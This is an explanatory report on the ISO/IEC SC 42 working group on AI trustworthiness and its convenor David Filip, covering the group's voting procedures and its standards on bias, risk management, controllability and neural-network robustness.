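# David Filip and the ISO/IEC Working Group on AI Trustworthiness (JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3)

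## The working group, its remit and its convenor

Working Group 3 (WG 3) writes international standards and reports on what makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems trustworthy. It belongs to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. SC 42 formed the group in October 2018 and appointed David Filip, an expert from the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), as its convenor. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them, so the group's influence depends on who adopts its documents.

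### From ISO and IEC down to WG 3

The full name, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, lists the largest unit first. ISO and IEC created JTC 1, their joint technical committee, in 1987 to write information technology standards. Its committees have since published 3,666 standards, and it has about 4,500 experts and 24 active subcommittees, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). SC 42 is the subcommittee for AI.

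SC 42 has five working groups. WG 1 handles foundations such as terminology, WG 2 data, WG 3 trustworthiness, WG 4 use cases and applications, and WG 5 the computational side of AI systems. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) also lists six active joint working groups, which SC 42 shares with committees in fields such as health informatics and finance. Experts in the working groups draft the documents, and SC 42 makes the formal decisions about them.

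The members of SC 42 are national bodies, each the one organisation that represents its country, such as NSAI for Ireland, ANSI for the United States and BIS for India. A national body nominates experts to the working groups and casts its country's vote. Some join as participating members (P-members), who must vote, and others as observers (O-members). In March 2019 there were 22 P-members and 14 O-members, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Diab, 2019), a set of slides by the committee's chair, Wael William Diab. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2020) listed 31 and 16. By September 2025 there were 49 P-members and 26 O-members, with more than 800 individual experts.

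JTC 1 set up SC 42 as a "systems integration entity". According to the University of Limerick's announcement of a talk by Filip, such a subcommittee writes documents in its own specialty for every other ISO and IEC committee to use. A WG 3 document on bias therefore stays general so that committees on medical equipment and road vehicles can both use it.

Those documents are of three kinds. An International Standard, which has no TS or TR before its number, has the highest standing and can set requirements or give guidance. A Technical Specification (TS) is also normative, meaning it lays down how something should be done, but it is provisional and used where a full standard would be premature. A Technical Report (TR) surveys a subject without setting requirements, so a company cannot sensibly claim to comply with one. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) lists WG 3 publications of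 all three kinds: ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on risk management; TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems; and TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness.

The process differs by document type from the start of a project. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records that the committee registered a new Technical Report immediately, but sent each proposed standard or Technical Specification to the national bodies for a twelve-week ballot.

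### What "trustworthiness" means here

WG 3 had "trustworthiness" in its title for about a year before JTC 1 agreed on a definition of the word. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) traces the common definition to an advisory group, AG 7, which met between December 2018 and September 2019 and proposed that trustworthiness is "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition now appears in TS 5723 (ISO, 2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general that a separate JTC 1 group maintains.

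Applying the definition first requires establishing who the stakeholders are and what they expect. With a system that scores loan applications, the bank may care most about accuracy, while the applicants want equal treatment and a reason for a refusal. The expectations must also be verifiable, meaning that somebody other than the developer should be able to check whether the system meets them. The definition does not set how trustworthy a system must be, and neither does WG 3's own overview, TR 24028, which excludes the specification of levels of trustworthiness from its scope (ISO/IEC, 2020).

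"Stakeholders' expectations" is too broad to test, so the committees break trustworthiness down into characteristics such as robustness, transparency and controllability. Robustness means that a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change. Transparency means that the people affected can get suitable information about the system. Controllability means that a person or another system can step in and change what it is doing. The group writes separate documents on separate characteristics partly because a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an image classifier may keep working despite noise and bad lighting although nobody can say how it reaches its answers.

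### From study group to working group

SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), it began with one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups. A study group explores a subject and reports back but does not write standards. Filip convened Study Group 2, on trustworthiness, and Barry Smith of NSAI was its secretary.

The study group lasted about six months. It finished a report on robustness, which SC 42 accepted at its second plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, on 8–12 October 2018. At the same meeting SC 42 formed WG 3, gave it the study group's unfinished items and approved its first three projects, all Technical Reports. Filip and Smith, the study group's officers, became WG 3's convenor and secretary.

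WG 3 also took on ethics, although SC 42's programme of work at first excluded "societal concerns". The Beijing meeting objected that the phrase was very broad and had meanings inside and outside JTC 1's field, and asked for the exclusion to be removed. ISO's Technical Management Board, which supervises the technical committees, agreed. In Sunnyvale, SC 42 then assigned the subject to WG 3 and WG 4 "for now", and in April 2019 it approved a WG 3 report on ethical and societal concerns.

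### The terms of reference

The formal remit is one line long. Diab gave it as "Standardization in the area of AI Trustworthiness". That rules out very little, and the areas of study that he listed under the same heading are more informative. They are probably the items that WG 3 inherited from the study group, or close to them:

- Ways to establish trust in AI systems through transparency, verifiability, explainability, controllability and the like. These properties let people outside the development team see what a system does, check claims about it, understand a particular output, or intervene.
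- Engineering pitfalls, together with the typical threats and risks to AI systems and the techniques for reducing them. Here the question is what goes wrong in practice. A project on risk management, which began as a German proposal, belongs under this item.
- Ways to achieve robustness, resiliency, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy. These are mostly properties of the system itself. Resiliency, for instance, concerns how well it recovers after a failure, and reliability whether it behaves as intended time after time.

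The first and third items are easy to confuse. An engineer can improve accuracy without telling anyone anything, but transparency always involves someone who needs information. The definition of trustworthiness requires both, because a system has to meet expectations and somebody has to be able to verify that it does.

The scope of ISO/IEC TR 24028 repeats Diab's three items almost word for word. However, Diab's third item covered approaches to "achieve" a set of properties, while the report covers approaches to "assess and achieve" them. The report also adds availability to those properties and drops robustness, which already had a separate report under way.

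SC 42 has since adjusted the remit, mostly by adding tasks. At its Tokyo plenary in October 2019, it asked WG 3 to compare verification and validation for traditional systems with what AI systems need. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. Both are harder when a system's behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. SC 42 also asked WG 3 and WG 4 to work out how to express requirements and acceptance criteria for AI systems.

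WG 3's one-line remit still covers functional safety, testing, security and privacy, but in practice the group shares these subjects with other committees. Functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, began as a WG 3 project in April 2020 and now has a joint working group with an IEC committee. A WG 3 proposal on testing AI systems led SC 42 to seek collaboration with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee in 2021, and the two now share a group on testing. Filip reported in October 2024 that WG 3 was following security and privacy projects in SC 27, JTC 1's security subcommittee.

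### Filip's appointments and other roles

A convenor leads a working group, runs its meetings and reports to the parent committee. Filip's background was in standards for the translation industry. The University of Limerick listed him as an officer of two committees for XLIFF, a file format for exchanging text between translation tools. He received a doctorate in analytic philosophy from Masaryk University in 2004. When he became the first convenor of WG 3, he was a research fellow at Trinity College Dublin with ADAPT, a research centre whose work on AI standards he had led since 2018.

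SC 42 reconfirmed Filip as convenor in October 2021, along with the convenors of WG 1, WG 2 and WG 4. Three years later, in Versailles, it appointed him for 2025 to 2027 by Resolution 346, with no objection or abstention on record. National bodies objected to several other resolutions that week, which makes the lack of objections to his appointment slightly more significant. The convenors of WG 1 and WG 4, who had both served since their groups began, stepped down at the end of 2024. WG 2 and WG 5 had already changed convenors. That left Filip as the only one of the five convenors who had led his group since it began. SC 42 listed him as convenor again in its business plan of September 2025.

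An undated speaker biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, says he joined Huawei, the Chinese technology company, in January 2021 as a JTC 1 strategist, and gives his title as Senior Director of Standards and Industry Development. He changed employers nine months before SC 42 reconfirmed him, but his formal standing stayed the same because a convenor's place in SC 42 comes through a national body. The 2024 and 2025 officer lists both place him under Ireland.

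Filip has held several other posts alongside this one, though the sources date them only roughly. The Limerick notice lists him as convenor of AG 3, a JTC 1 advisory group on open source software, chair of Ireland's national committee on AI, and head of the Irish delegation to SC 42. The notice is undated but probably comes from 2019, because it describes AG 7 as active and JTC 1 disbanded that group in November 2019. The CPDP biography, which cannot be earlier than 2021, still lists both Irish posts and adds the Irish delegation to JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards, but it does not list AG 3. He was also one of SC 42's liaison officers to the committees on cloud computing and on terminology, at least in 2020.

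Two of these jobs conflict slightly, because a head of delegation puts forward a country's position, while a convenor should be neutral between countries. One person can do both, but a remark by Filip needs to be labelled with the post he spoke from.

According to ADAPT, Filip received NSAI's 1997 Award for chairing the Irish AI committee and convening WG 3. Despite its name, NSAI gives the award every year, to a few members of its committees for their contribution to standards over many years.

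### Ireland's part

NSAI does two jobs for WG 3. As a national body, it takes part in SC 42 like any other P-member and works out its positions through a "mirror" committee, a domestic panel that follows the international one. Filip has chaired this committee, TC 2/SC 18. It had 46 members in 2025, according to NSAI's table, making it the largest of NSAI's information technology panels. It also follows JTC 21, so Irish experts on the international and the European work belong to the same committee.

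NSAI also provides the secretariat, which helps the convenor run the group. Barry Smith was the first secretary. Noleen Campbell held the post later, and Aditya Mohan held it by October 2024 and still did in September 2025. The convenor and secretary have therefore both come from NSAI since 2018. Irish experts have also gained other posts in SC 42, though none of Ireland's posts gives it a second vote. Marta Janczarski became convenor of WG 1 for 2025 to 2027, and Mohan is SC 42's convenor for the joint group on AI in finance.

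## How experts and national bodies reach decisions

Experts write WG 3's documents, and national bodies later vote on them. Under the Directives, Part 1, which set the procedures for all ISO and IEC technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026), the experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. So an expert can help write a clause and then see their own country vote against it. WG 3 itself works by consensus and can only make recommendations to SC 42.

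Rossi (2026), ISO's director of standardization, announced in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that one rulebook would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements from 5 October 2026. The thresholds below come from that rulebook. The votes of October 2024 took place under the previous edition and ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024), when some time limits were different.

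### From idea to publication

An idea often starts as a preliminary work item (PWI), a topic that SC 42 registers with a title, a scope and a group to explore it. WG 3's experts use this optional stage to find out whether a topic warrants a document, and sometimes it warrants more than one. The item on human oversight (PWI 18966) produced a project on guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, and WG 3 then kept the item open to prepare a second proposal, on governance. WG 3 had six preliminary work items running in October 2024. Under the new rules, an item lapses if it does not reach the proposal stage within 24 months.

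National bodies then vote on whether to start the work, in a new project ballot (NP ballot). The proposer justifies the project on a standard form, attaches a draft or at least an outline, and names someone to lead it. Working groups are not among the bodies that may propose a project, so WG 3 makes a recommendation, and SC 42 passes a resolution asking its committee manager to launch the ballot.

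If the project passes, its editor and the experts write a working draft, mostly in video calls. Under the new rules, a project leader runs the project and an optional project editor looks after the text. SC 42's 2024 resolutions use "project editor" for the person in charge. The editor has to follow the group's instructions about the text. The drafting stage lasts until the experts agree that the draft is ready for the national bodies.

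SC 42 then circulates it as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks. Countries comment on the draft but do not vote at this stage. The experts go through the comments in "comment resolution" meetings and must respond to each one, which can take months. A European committee draft on AI risk management drew more than 1,300 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). SC 42's chair, not WG 3's convenor, judges whether there is enough agreement to move on. The chair can also skip the committee draft, and the stage is optional for a Technical Specification.

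After that, the process depends on the type of document. A full standard goes to ballot as a draft International Standard, then again as a final draft if the experts make technical changes. A Technical Specification has one draft ballot, unless technical changes require another.

| Ballot | Who votes | Time | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| New project | SC 42's P-members | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds in favour, and experts from at least five of the countries that voted yes |
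| Draft International Standard | All national bodies | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft International Standard | All national bodies | 6 weeks | The same |
| Draft Technical Specification | SC 42's P-members | 8 weeks | Two-thirds in favour |

Abstentions do not count in any of these ballots, and neither do "no" votes submitted without reasons. If the ballot is on a draft, the reasons must be technical. A country also cannot vote "yes" on condition that the text changes.

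When only P-members vote, the one-quarter rule for full standards raises the approval needed from two-thirds to three-quarters. If 24 P-members vote yes and 8 vote no, exactly a quarter of the votes are against, and the draft passes. If one country outside SC 42 also votes no, 9 of the 33 votes are against (27%), and the draft fails.

WG 3 goes through the comments again after the ballot on a draft standard or specification. Once a standard reaches its final draft, technical changes are no longer possible, and any comments are held for the next revision. The central office then has six weeks to correct errors and publish. TS 12791, on unwanted bias, for example, needed two draft ballots and took about 32 months from its approval as a project on 14 February 2022 to its publication in October 2024.

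### What the convenor can do

Apart from running meetings and reporting to SC 42, Filip has only a few formal powers and duties. He can invite a guest for up to two meetings, and he has to report experts who have stopped contributing. The central office removes them if their national body gives no satisfactory answer. If too few countries support a project and a second call for experts fails, he and SC 42's secretariat decide whether it should continue, though they need a higher body's permission to continue with fewer countries than the minimum. He can propose skipping the committee draft, but the chair decides.

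The neutrality rules are slightly looser for a convenor than for a chair. Both must set aside any national position, but a chair also cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee. The ISO/IEC clause on convenors does not repeat that ban, which is probably why Filip could also head the Irish delegation. A chair can serve at most nine years, whereas SC 42 can reappoint a convenor any number of times, for up to three years each time. SC 42 must now hold a call for other candidates, open for at least six weeks, before each term ends, which for WG 3 means before the end of 2027.

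### Two votes from October 2024

Filip's October 2024 report gives two ballot results. In the vote on whether to launch a proposal on the risks of generative AI, 23 were in favour, 6 were against and 11 abstained. Filip reported support as 79.3%, which is 23 of the 29 votes for or against. Support was 57.5% of all 40 responses.

This vote was an internal SC 42 ballot on whether to hold the NP ballot, so it did not start the project. Today a committee decision of that kind needs a simple majority unless the rules specify otherwise, so 15 of the 29 votes would have been enough. The NP ballot would have needed 20 of 29. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 business plan of September 2025 lists "addressing risks in genAI" among the new areas of work, so the NP ballot probably succeeded.

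The second ballot on TS 12791 went 28:1:11, which is 96.6% in favour. The single "no" could not stop publication.

Eleven countries abstained each time. ISO/IEC encourage a national body to abstain when it has no expert input or its own members disagree, so an abstention does not imply mild opposition. Abstaining also meets a P-member's duty to vote. NSAI has a default voting policy to ensure that it deals with every ballot. So 40 responses probably do not mean that 40 countries studied the text closely.

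### Consensus with objections on the record

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from "any important part of the concerned interests". It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide case by case whether an objector is an important part of those interests. If so, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if they fail, they can record it and proceed. The objector can appeal. This test does not apply to formal ballots on drafts, which are decided only by the vote count.

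This leaves a lot to the leaders' judgement, and they are also responsible for finishing documents on time. The main safeguard is that they do not control the later ballots.

Objections were common at the Versailles plenary in October 2024. Of the 34 resolutions that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 passed there, nine had at least one country against them, and the United Kingdom objected to six of those nine. Two of the nine launched NP ballots that WG 3 had recommended:

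- Resolution 354 launched the ballot on a Technical Specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems. Australia, the UK and the United States objected, and Brazil, Germany and Luxembourg abstained.
- Resolution 355 launched the ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the UK objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained.

The resolutions don't record the reasons for the objections. Losing at this point did the objectors little harm, since they could vote no again in the twelve-week ballot. But they would have needed other countries to join them, because when 29 countries vote for or against a project, it takes ten no votes to block it.

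The outcomes of both ballots are unclear. The 2025 business plan mentions a new area called "resilience assessment", which may be the reliability proposal under another name. It does not mention the ethics template, although it lists three other proposals that SC 42 sent to ballot in Versailles. That suggests the template failed or stalled, but the list is only a summary.

Other proposals never reached a ballot. The experts do much of the selection before any country has to vote. Filip listed five proposals that WG 3 expected to recommend that week, but only reliability and the ethics template were on his final list. The other three, which he marked "needs more work", covered watermarking, the governance of human oversight, and the extension of WG 3's robustness methods to other kinds of algorithm. For watermarking, SC 42 set up a liaison with ISO's committee on graphical symbols. The oversight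 item got a new editor, Nicholas Poirier of Canada, and was still preliminary in September 2025, according to ETUC.

### Rewriting the scope of the nudging standard

In Versailles, WG 3 proposed new wording for the scope of ISO/IEC 25029, a document on AI-enhanced nudging, which is the use of AI to steer people's choices without forcing them. The scope briefly states what the document covers, so small changes to it can matter. Filip set out the old and new versions and gave reasons for most of the changes.

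| Old wording | New wording | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| "methodologies" | "a methodology" | One consistent method instead of several competing ones |
| "also provides requirements" | "also specifies requirements" | A more precise verb |
| Indicators apply "both horizontally (by industry and sectors) and vertically" | The document applies "horizontally" | To avoid confusion |
| "processes for self-assessment or/and third-party audits" | Deleted | To keep the text neutral on conformity assessment |
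| "civil society or individuals" | "individuals, groups of individuals and society as a whole" | To match ISO/IEC 42005, on AI impact assessment |

The new version also drops the phrase "by organizations" after "nudging mechanisms", without a stated reason.

Most of this is tidying up, and Filip's heading calls the whole change editorial, but the deletion about audits changes what the standard covers. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. The supplier, a customer or an independent auditor can do the checking. A neutral standard sets requirements and leaves open who checks them. The old scope included processes for two of these routes. Removing them makes the standard usable with any route, but readers who want an audit procedure will have to find one elsewhere.

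SC 42 passed separate resolutions that week on the scopes of two other documents, but its only resolution on nudging, Resolution 357, extended the project from 18 months to 36 and moved publication to April 2027. The UK abstained. A year later, ETUC's newsletter described the nudging draft with a single "methodology" and no mention of audits, but still used the words "both horizontally and vertically". The audit deletion seems to have been kept, but the rest of the new wording may not have been, unless ETUC copied part of its description from an older text.

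### Workload, delay and who can take part

WG 3 held 41 teleconferences between the April and October 2024 plenaries, or about three every two weeks. Human oversight and the group's planning work were the subject of six calls each, and ethics and reliability of five each. No expert had to attend every call, but a country that wanted a say on every project needed several people with time to take part.

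WG 3 cancelled two meetings on the third part of its neural network robustness series because nobody had sent in contributions, and Filip asked for "more robust expert engagement". That project had already moved to a 36-month schedule. Five of the nine approved projects on his list had received extra time or got it that week. The specification on explainability, TS 6254, had a nine-month extension to November 2024 but came out only in September 2025.

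Critics often say that international standards take too long, and the bias specification shows why this matters for AI. SC 42 approved the project nine months before the release of ChatGPT and published the result almost two years after it. The document covers classification and regression systems, which sort cases into categories or predict numbers. It is still useful for a bank that scores loans, but it does not cover the chatbots that had become widespread in the meantime.

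Under the new rules, Rossi explains, every project must reach approval within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, though a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. Projects can no longer be moved to a longer schedule. This puts pressure on slow projects but does not bring in more contributors, so a project that lacks them, like the robustness one, could be cancelled.

Critics also say that the system favours those who can pay. Neither ISO nor IEC pays the experts, so an employer usually covers their time and travel. A large technology company can afford this more easily than a consumer group or a small firm. Filip's figures are consistent with this criticism but do not prove it, because his report does not show who attended the calls.

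The number of countries in SC 42 grew by about 15% in the year to September 2025, and roughly a third of them are developing countries. Its plenaries draw about 250 people, half of them online. These figures show that more countries can join, but they are weaker evidence of influence, because a member may abstain on most ballots and send nobody to the drafting calls. SC 42 named "call fatigue" as a problem. It also surveyed its members in 2025 on how they recruit and keep experts, following a Canadian proposal to make participation easier.

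Online drafting reduces travel costs. Experts now work on a shared platform, Online Standards Development, and ETUC notes that self-paced training on it takes about three hours. In 2024 the platform could not handle ballots held in parallel with Europe, so work on the transparency standard had to move off it. People outside the committees do not benefit from the platform, because drafts are confidential until public consultation. During consultation, NSAI lets anyone comment through a web portal. NSAI also planned work for 2026 on supporting small and medium-sized firms.

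The third reply is that outside organisations can take part as liaisons, though without a vote. SC 42 has more than 85 liaisons. Most are with other committees, but 23 are with outside organisations in category A. Category A organisations can nominate experts, propose new projects, and submit comments that are treated the same as a country's. A union federation or consumer association can apply if it is non-profit, has members across a broad region and has relevant expertise. Liaisons can influence SC 42's work, as the OECD did when it proposed a project that SC 42 took on. However, the OECD is an intergovernmental organisation with a large staff, and a small consumer group would still have to find someone to attend the calls.

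The replies answer the complaint about access better than the one about cost. Making the process faster could even worsen the inequality, because an eight-week ballot or a skipped committee draft gives a small delegation less time to find an expert, read the text and agree on a position at home.

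## What the group has produced and what it is working on

WG 3's first publication was TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a 43-page survey of what can go wrong with AI systems and what developers can do about it. It covers attacks such as data poisoning, where someone corrupts the examples a system learns from, and more ordinary problems such as biased data, software defects and failing hardware. It does not set levels of trustworthiness, so nobody can use it to show that a system is trustworthy enough. A likely reason is that the characteristics that matter depend on the sector, the product and the technology, according to a note to the report's definition of trustworthiness. A single scale would have to rank an accurate medical system that leaks patient data against a less accurate one that keeps the data private, and there is no general answer to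 which is more trustworthy.

Most of the later documents also describe what to measure and leave the pass mark to the organisation that uses them.

However, the group has begun to return to the question of levels. TR 42106 is an overview of "differentiated benchmarking" of quality characteristics, and the group is collecting ideas for "trustworthiness fact labels" in a preliminary item (42117). In October 2024 Filip described the labels as at an early stage, and by then the group had moved any normative sequel to TR 42106 into the same item. TR 42106 was due in May 2025, but in April 2026 it was still missing from the publications listed in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue page from the standards retailer iTeh.

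### The documents by subject

By April 2026 WG 3 had 13 publications: five Technical Reports, four Technical Specifications and four full standards. The statuses of most drafts below date from May or June 2026, so some have probably changed since.

| Subject | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | TR 24028 (2020) | |
| Risk management | 23894 (2023) | TS 25568 on generative AI, committee draft |
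| Bias | TR 24027 (2021), TS 12791 (2024) | |
| Explainability | TS 6254 (2025) | |
| Transparency | 12792 (by April 2026) | |
| Quality | 25059 (2023), TS 25058 (2024) | 25059 second edition, draft standard after its ballot; 25058 second edition, working draft |
| Control and oversight | TS 8200 (2024) | 42105, draft standard |
| Ethics | TR 24368 (2022) | TS 22443, approval stage |
| Neural network robustness | TR 24029-1 (2021), 24029-2 (2023) | 24029-3, draft standard after its ballot |
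| Functional safety | TR 5469 (2024) | Now with a joint group |
| Nudging | | 25029, planned for April 2027 |
| Benchmarking | | TR 42106, overdue |

A document's formal status is a poor guide to how much it requires. The five Technical Reports only provide information, but ISO/IEC 23894, a full standard, only gives guidance, as do the drafts on human oversight, ethics and generative AI. ISO/IEC 25059 and 12792 standardise vocabulary and structure, which makes claims about different systems easier to compare but does not set a minimum for those systems to meet. The third part of the robustness series and the standard on nudging, both still drafts, contain the clearest requirements.

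ISO/IEC 23894 describes how an organisation can manage AI risk as part of its normal work. The organisation sets its objectives, looks for sources of risk that could affect them, estimates how likely and how serious the consequences are, and decides what to do. The standard uses ISO's general definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the result depends heavily on which objectives the organisation picks. A lender that leaves fair treatment out of its objectives could follow every step without noticing the people it wrongly refuses. The standard reduces this problem by suggesting AI-related objectives, though users can adapt the guidance to their own context. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is an identical European edition.

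TR 24027 covers how to measure bias, and TS 12791 covers how to address it. TR 24027 defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups. Under that definition bias isn't always bad, since a loan model has to treat likely defaulters differently from everyone else. This is why the title of TS 12791 refers to "unwanted" bias.

TS 6254, on explainability, matches methods of explanation to the purposes of different people, such as regulators and end users. ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, provides a taxonomy of the information people might need about a system. It helps suppliers and customers mean the same thing by entries such as limitations or data sources, but it does not cover how much a supplier must disclose.

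ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the general quality model for software to AI systems. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary on a software quality website, the standard adds six sub-characteristics and redefines functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". For example, an image classifier that mislabels one picture in a hundred may be working as well as anyone expects. The first edition covers the quality of the product itself and its quality in use. The second adds a model for AI services and is expected in July 2027, according to a European listing, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*. TS 25058 explains how to evaluate a system against the quality model. Its replacement will add a set of measures and should become a full standard, since ISO lists it without the "TS".

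TS 8200 breaks controllability into practical problems. An operator has to be able to observe the system's state, and taking control uses time and other resources. The system also needs a safe way to behave while it is unclear who is in charge. All of these problems arise when a car hands control back to a distracted driver. According to ISO, ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. National bodies began voting on the draft in November 2025. At the end of May 2026, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, still listed it as a draft.

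The ethics report, TR 24368, surveys concerns and principles and, according to ISO, does not advocate any one value system. TS 22443 is more practical and gives organisations guidance on identifying and addressing such concerns during a system's life. ISO says it expands existing standards on governance, management systems and impact assessment, and that it reached the approval stage on 18 May 2026.

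### Robustness of neural networks

Neural networks, which learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights, can fail unexpectedly when their inputs change. For example, an edit to an image that a person would hardly notice can change the network's answer. TR 24029-1 gives background on ways to assess this problem. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and Part 3 covers statistical methods, which use samples. Filip's October 2024 slides mistakenly give Part 3 the title of Part 2, but ISO lists it as a methodology for statistical methods.

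An example invented for this report shows what a formal method proves. A system takes two inputs, a and b, and calculates the score 2a − b. It accepts a case if the score is positive and rejects it if negative. At (1, 1) the score is 1, so the system accepts the case.

Suppose each input can change by up to 0.2. The score is lowest when a falls to 0.8 and b rises to 1.2, which gives 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. The score therefore stays at 0.4 or more, and the class holds for every change up to that size, including those nobody has tested. With changes of up to 0.4, the lowest score is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the class may change, and the point (0.6, 1.4) is a counterexample. In general, the lowest score is 1 minus three times the permitted change, so the guarantee holds only for changes below one third.

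Finding the worst case in a real network takes software. Some tools search for an input that breaks the property. Others use abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single points. These ranges tend to be wider than the true ones. If the calculated range for the score stays above zero, the proof is sound, but if it dips below zero, there may still be no real input that causes a flip. The methods in Part 2, published in July 2023 (ISO, 2023), can therefore produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

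Even a successful proof is narrow. The one above covers only one starting point and one size of change. Someone also had to choose the value 0.2, and the proof isn't evidence that accepting the case was right in the first place.

Statistical methods cover more cases but give up certainty. In the invented example, if changes of up to 0.4 are random and all equally likely, about 1 in 64 flips the class. A tester who tries 100 random changes has roughly a one in five chance of seeing no flip. The failure rate of 1.6% is acceptable if the organisation tolerates 2%, but not if it tolerates only 1%. An attacker would aim for the corner where the flip happens instead of choosing changes at random.

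The draft of Part 3 that ISO (2025) circulated in December 2025 treats attacks separately from other robustness concerns. It measures how often a network misclassifies inputs that an attack algorithm has altered within a fixed limit. For other concerns, an organisation must first define the domain in which it intends the system to work. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and a cheap microphone test its robustness inside that domain, while Austrian German tests it outside. Using the system with 80% male speakers when the intended mix is half and half also counts as a robustness concern, even though no individual voice is unusual.

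The organisation then picks a method. It can measure how much performance drops between normal and abnormal conditions. It can also run targeted tests, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a text to see whether the output changes, or estimate the probability of rare failures by simulation. Two further methods, based on how well the data separates and on the curvature of the network's output, are suitable only for comparing networks.

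Some of the techniques provide only weak evidence by themselves. For example, the draft treats low entropy, meaning that a network spreads little probability over alternative answers, as a sign of robustness. But a network can also assign high probability to a wrong answer, in which case low entropy may hide the error.

Part 3 requires the organisation to identify and document risks to robustness, and to test disturbances both separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. It must repeat the assessment during operation, at intervals that depend on the risk. If the network keeps learning after release, the organisation must test each updated version on both the old and the new data. For methods that give a pass or fail, it must also set a threshold before the assessment and justify the choice.

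The draft does not set the threshold. One company could accept a 10% drop in accuracy and another 1%, and both could call their systems robust. WG 3 made the same choice in TR 24028. Leaving the threshold open is reasonable for a document that has to serve both hospitals and games companies, and an auditor can at least challenge the written justification. But a buyer who sees only the word "robust" learns very little. ISO's page showed in June 2026 that voting on the draft had closed.

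### How the group looks for gaps

A roadmapping subgroup, which David Wotton and Harm Ellens led in October 2024, looks for subjects missing from the group's programme. Its main tool is a table, the group's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*. A version from about 2022 had 42 rows for characteristics and related terms and 20 columns for documents, some of them from other groups. Codes in the cells showed what each document contributed, such as a definition or guidance. Five rows were empty: traceability, human dignity, maintenance, calibration and certification. Safety had two entries, both early definitions that the experts had since abandoned.

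The matrix also shows that some words have more than one meaning. In TR 24028, bias meant "favouritism"; in TR 24027, it meant a systematic difference in treatment; and in a report on software testing, it meant the distance between a prediction and a fair one. In 2024, Filip still listed terminology as a key issue, with the overlap between "oversight" in WG 3 and "human-machine teaming" in WG 4 as one example. A full row in the matrix is weaker evidence than an empty one, because a code shows only that a document deals with a subject, not how well.

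The subgroup also compares its list with outside frameworks to find what it may have missed. A comparison with the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, led to proposals for new characteristics in the matrix. Filip also lists gap analyses of the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework, but elsewhere in the same report he says the group was "likely" to make the Singapore comparison.

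In October 2024, Filip reported gaps in two areas, safety in general and the robustness of AI systems other than neural networks. WG 3's unfinished item on other kinds of algorithm (24029-5) relates to the second gap. A year later, SC 42's plan included resilience assessment and AI incident reporting among its new areas of work. Both relate to safety, but neither is a standard on safety in general, and the plan did not mention robustness beyond neural networks. The subgroup's proposal on generative AI did become a project.

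### General-purpose models and agents

Much of the programme suits a system with one task and a fixed range of inputs, such as a road-sign classifier. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and an agent built on one can take a long series of actions with little supervision.

The process documents apply fairly well to agents. An organisation can use the risk management steps in ISO/IEC 23894 or the transparency taxonomy in 12792 for an agent as easily as for a classifier. TS 8200 is also relevant, because somebody who stops an agent halfway through reorganising a database needs to know what state the database is in. The difficulty is speed, because an agent may finish hundreds of steps before anyone looks.

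The technical documents fit less well. TS 12791 does not cover chatbots in general, but it applies when a company uses one to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject", since that is classification. The robustness series covers language models, because they are neural networks, and Part 3 includes tests on text. But its first step is to define the intended domain, and a general-purpose model hardly has one. "Unchanged output" is also harder to define when two differently worded answers can both be right. Part 3 allows outputs to vary within a limit, but then somebody has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

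A preliminary item on "operational design domains" (42108) could help with the first problem. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. In September 2024, SC 42's members were voting on whether to take the item further. The idea is probably more useful to a company that restricts a model to answering tax questions than to the model's developer.

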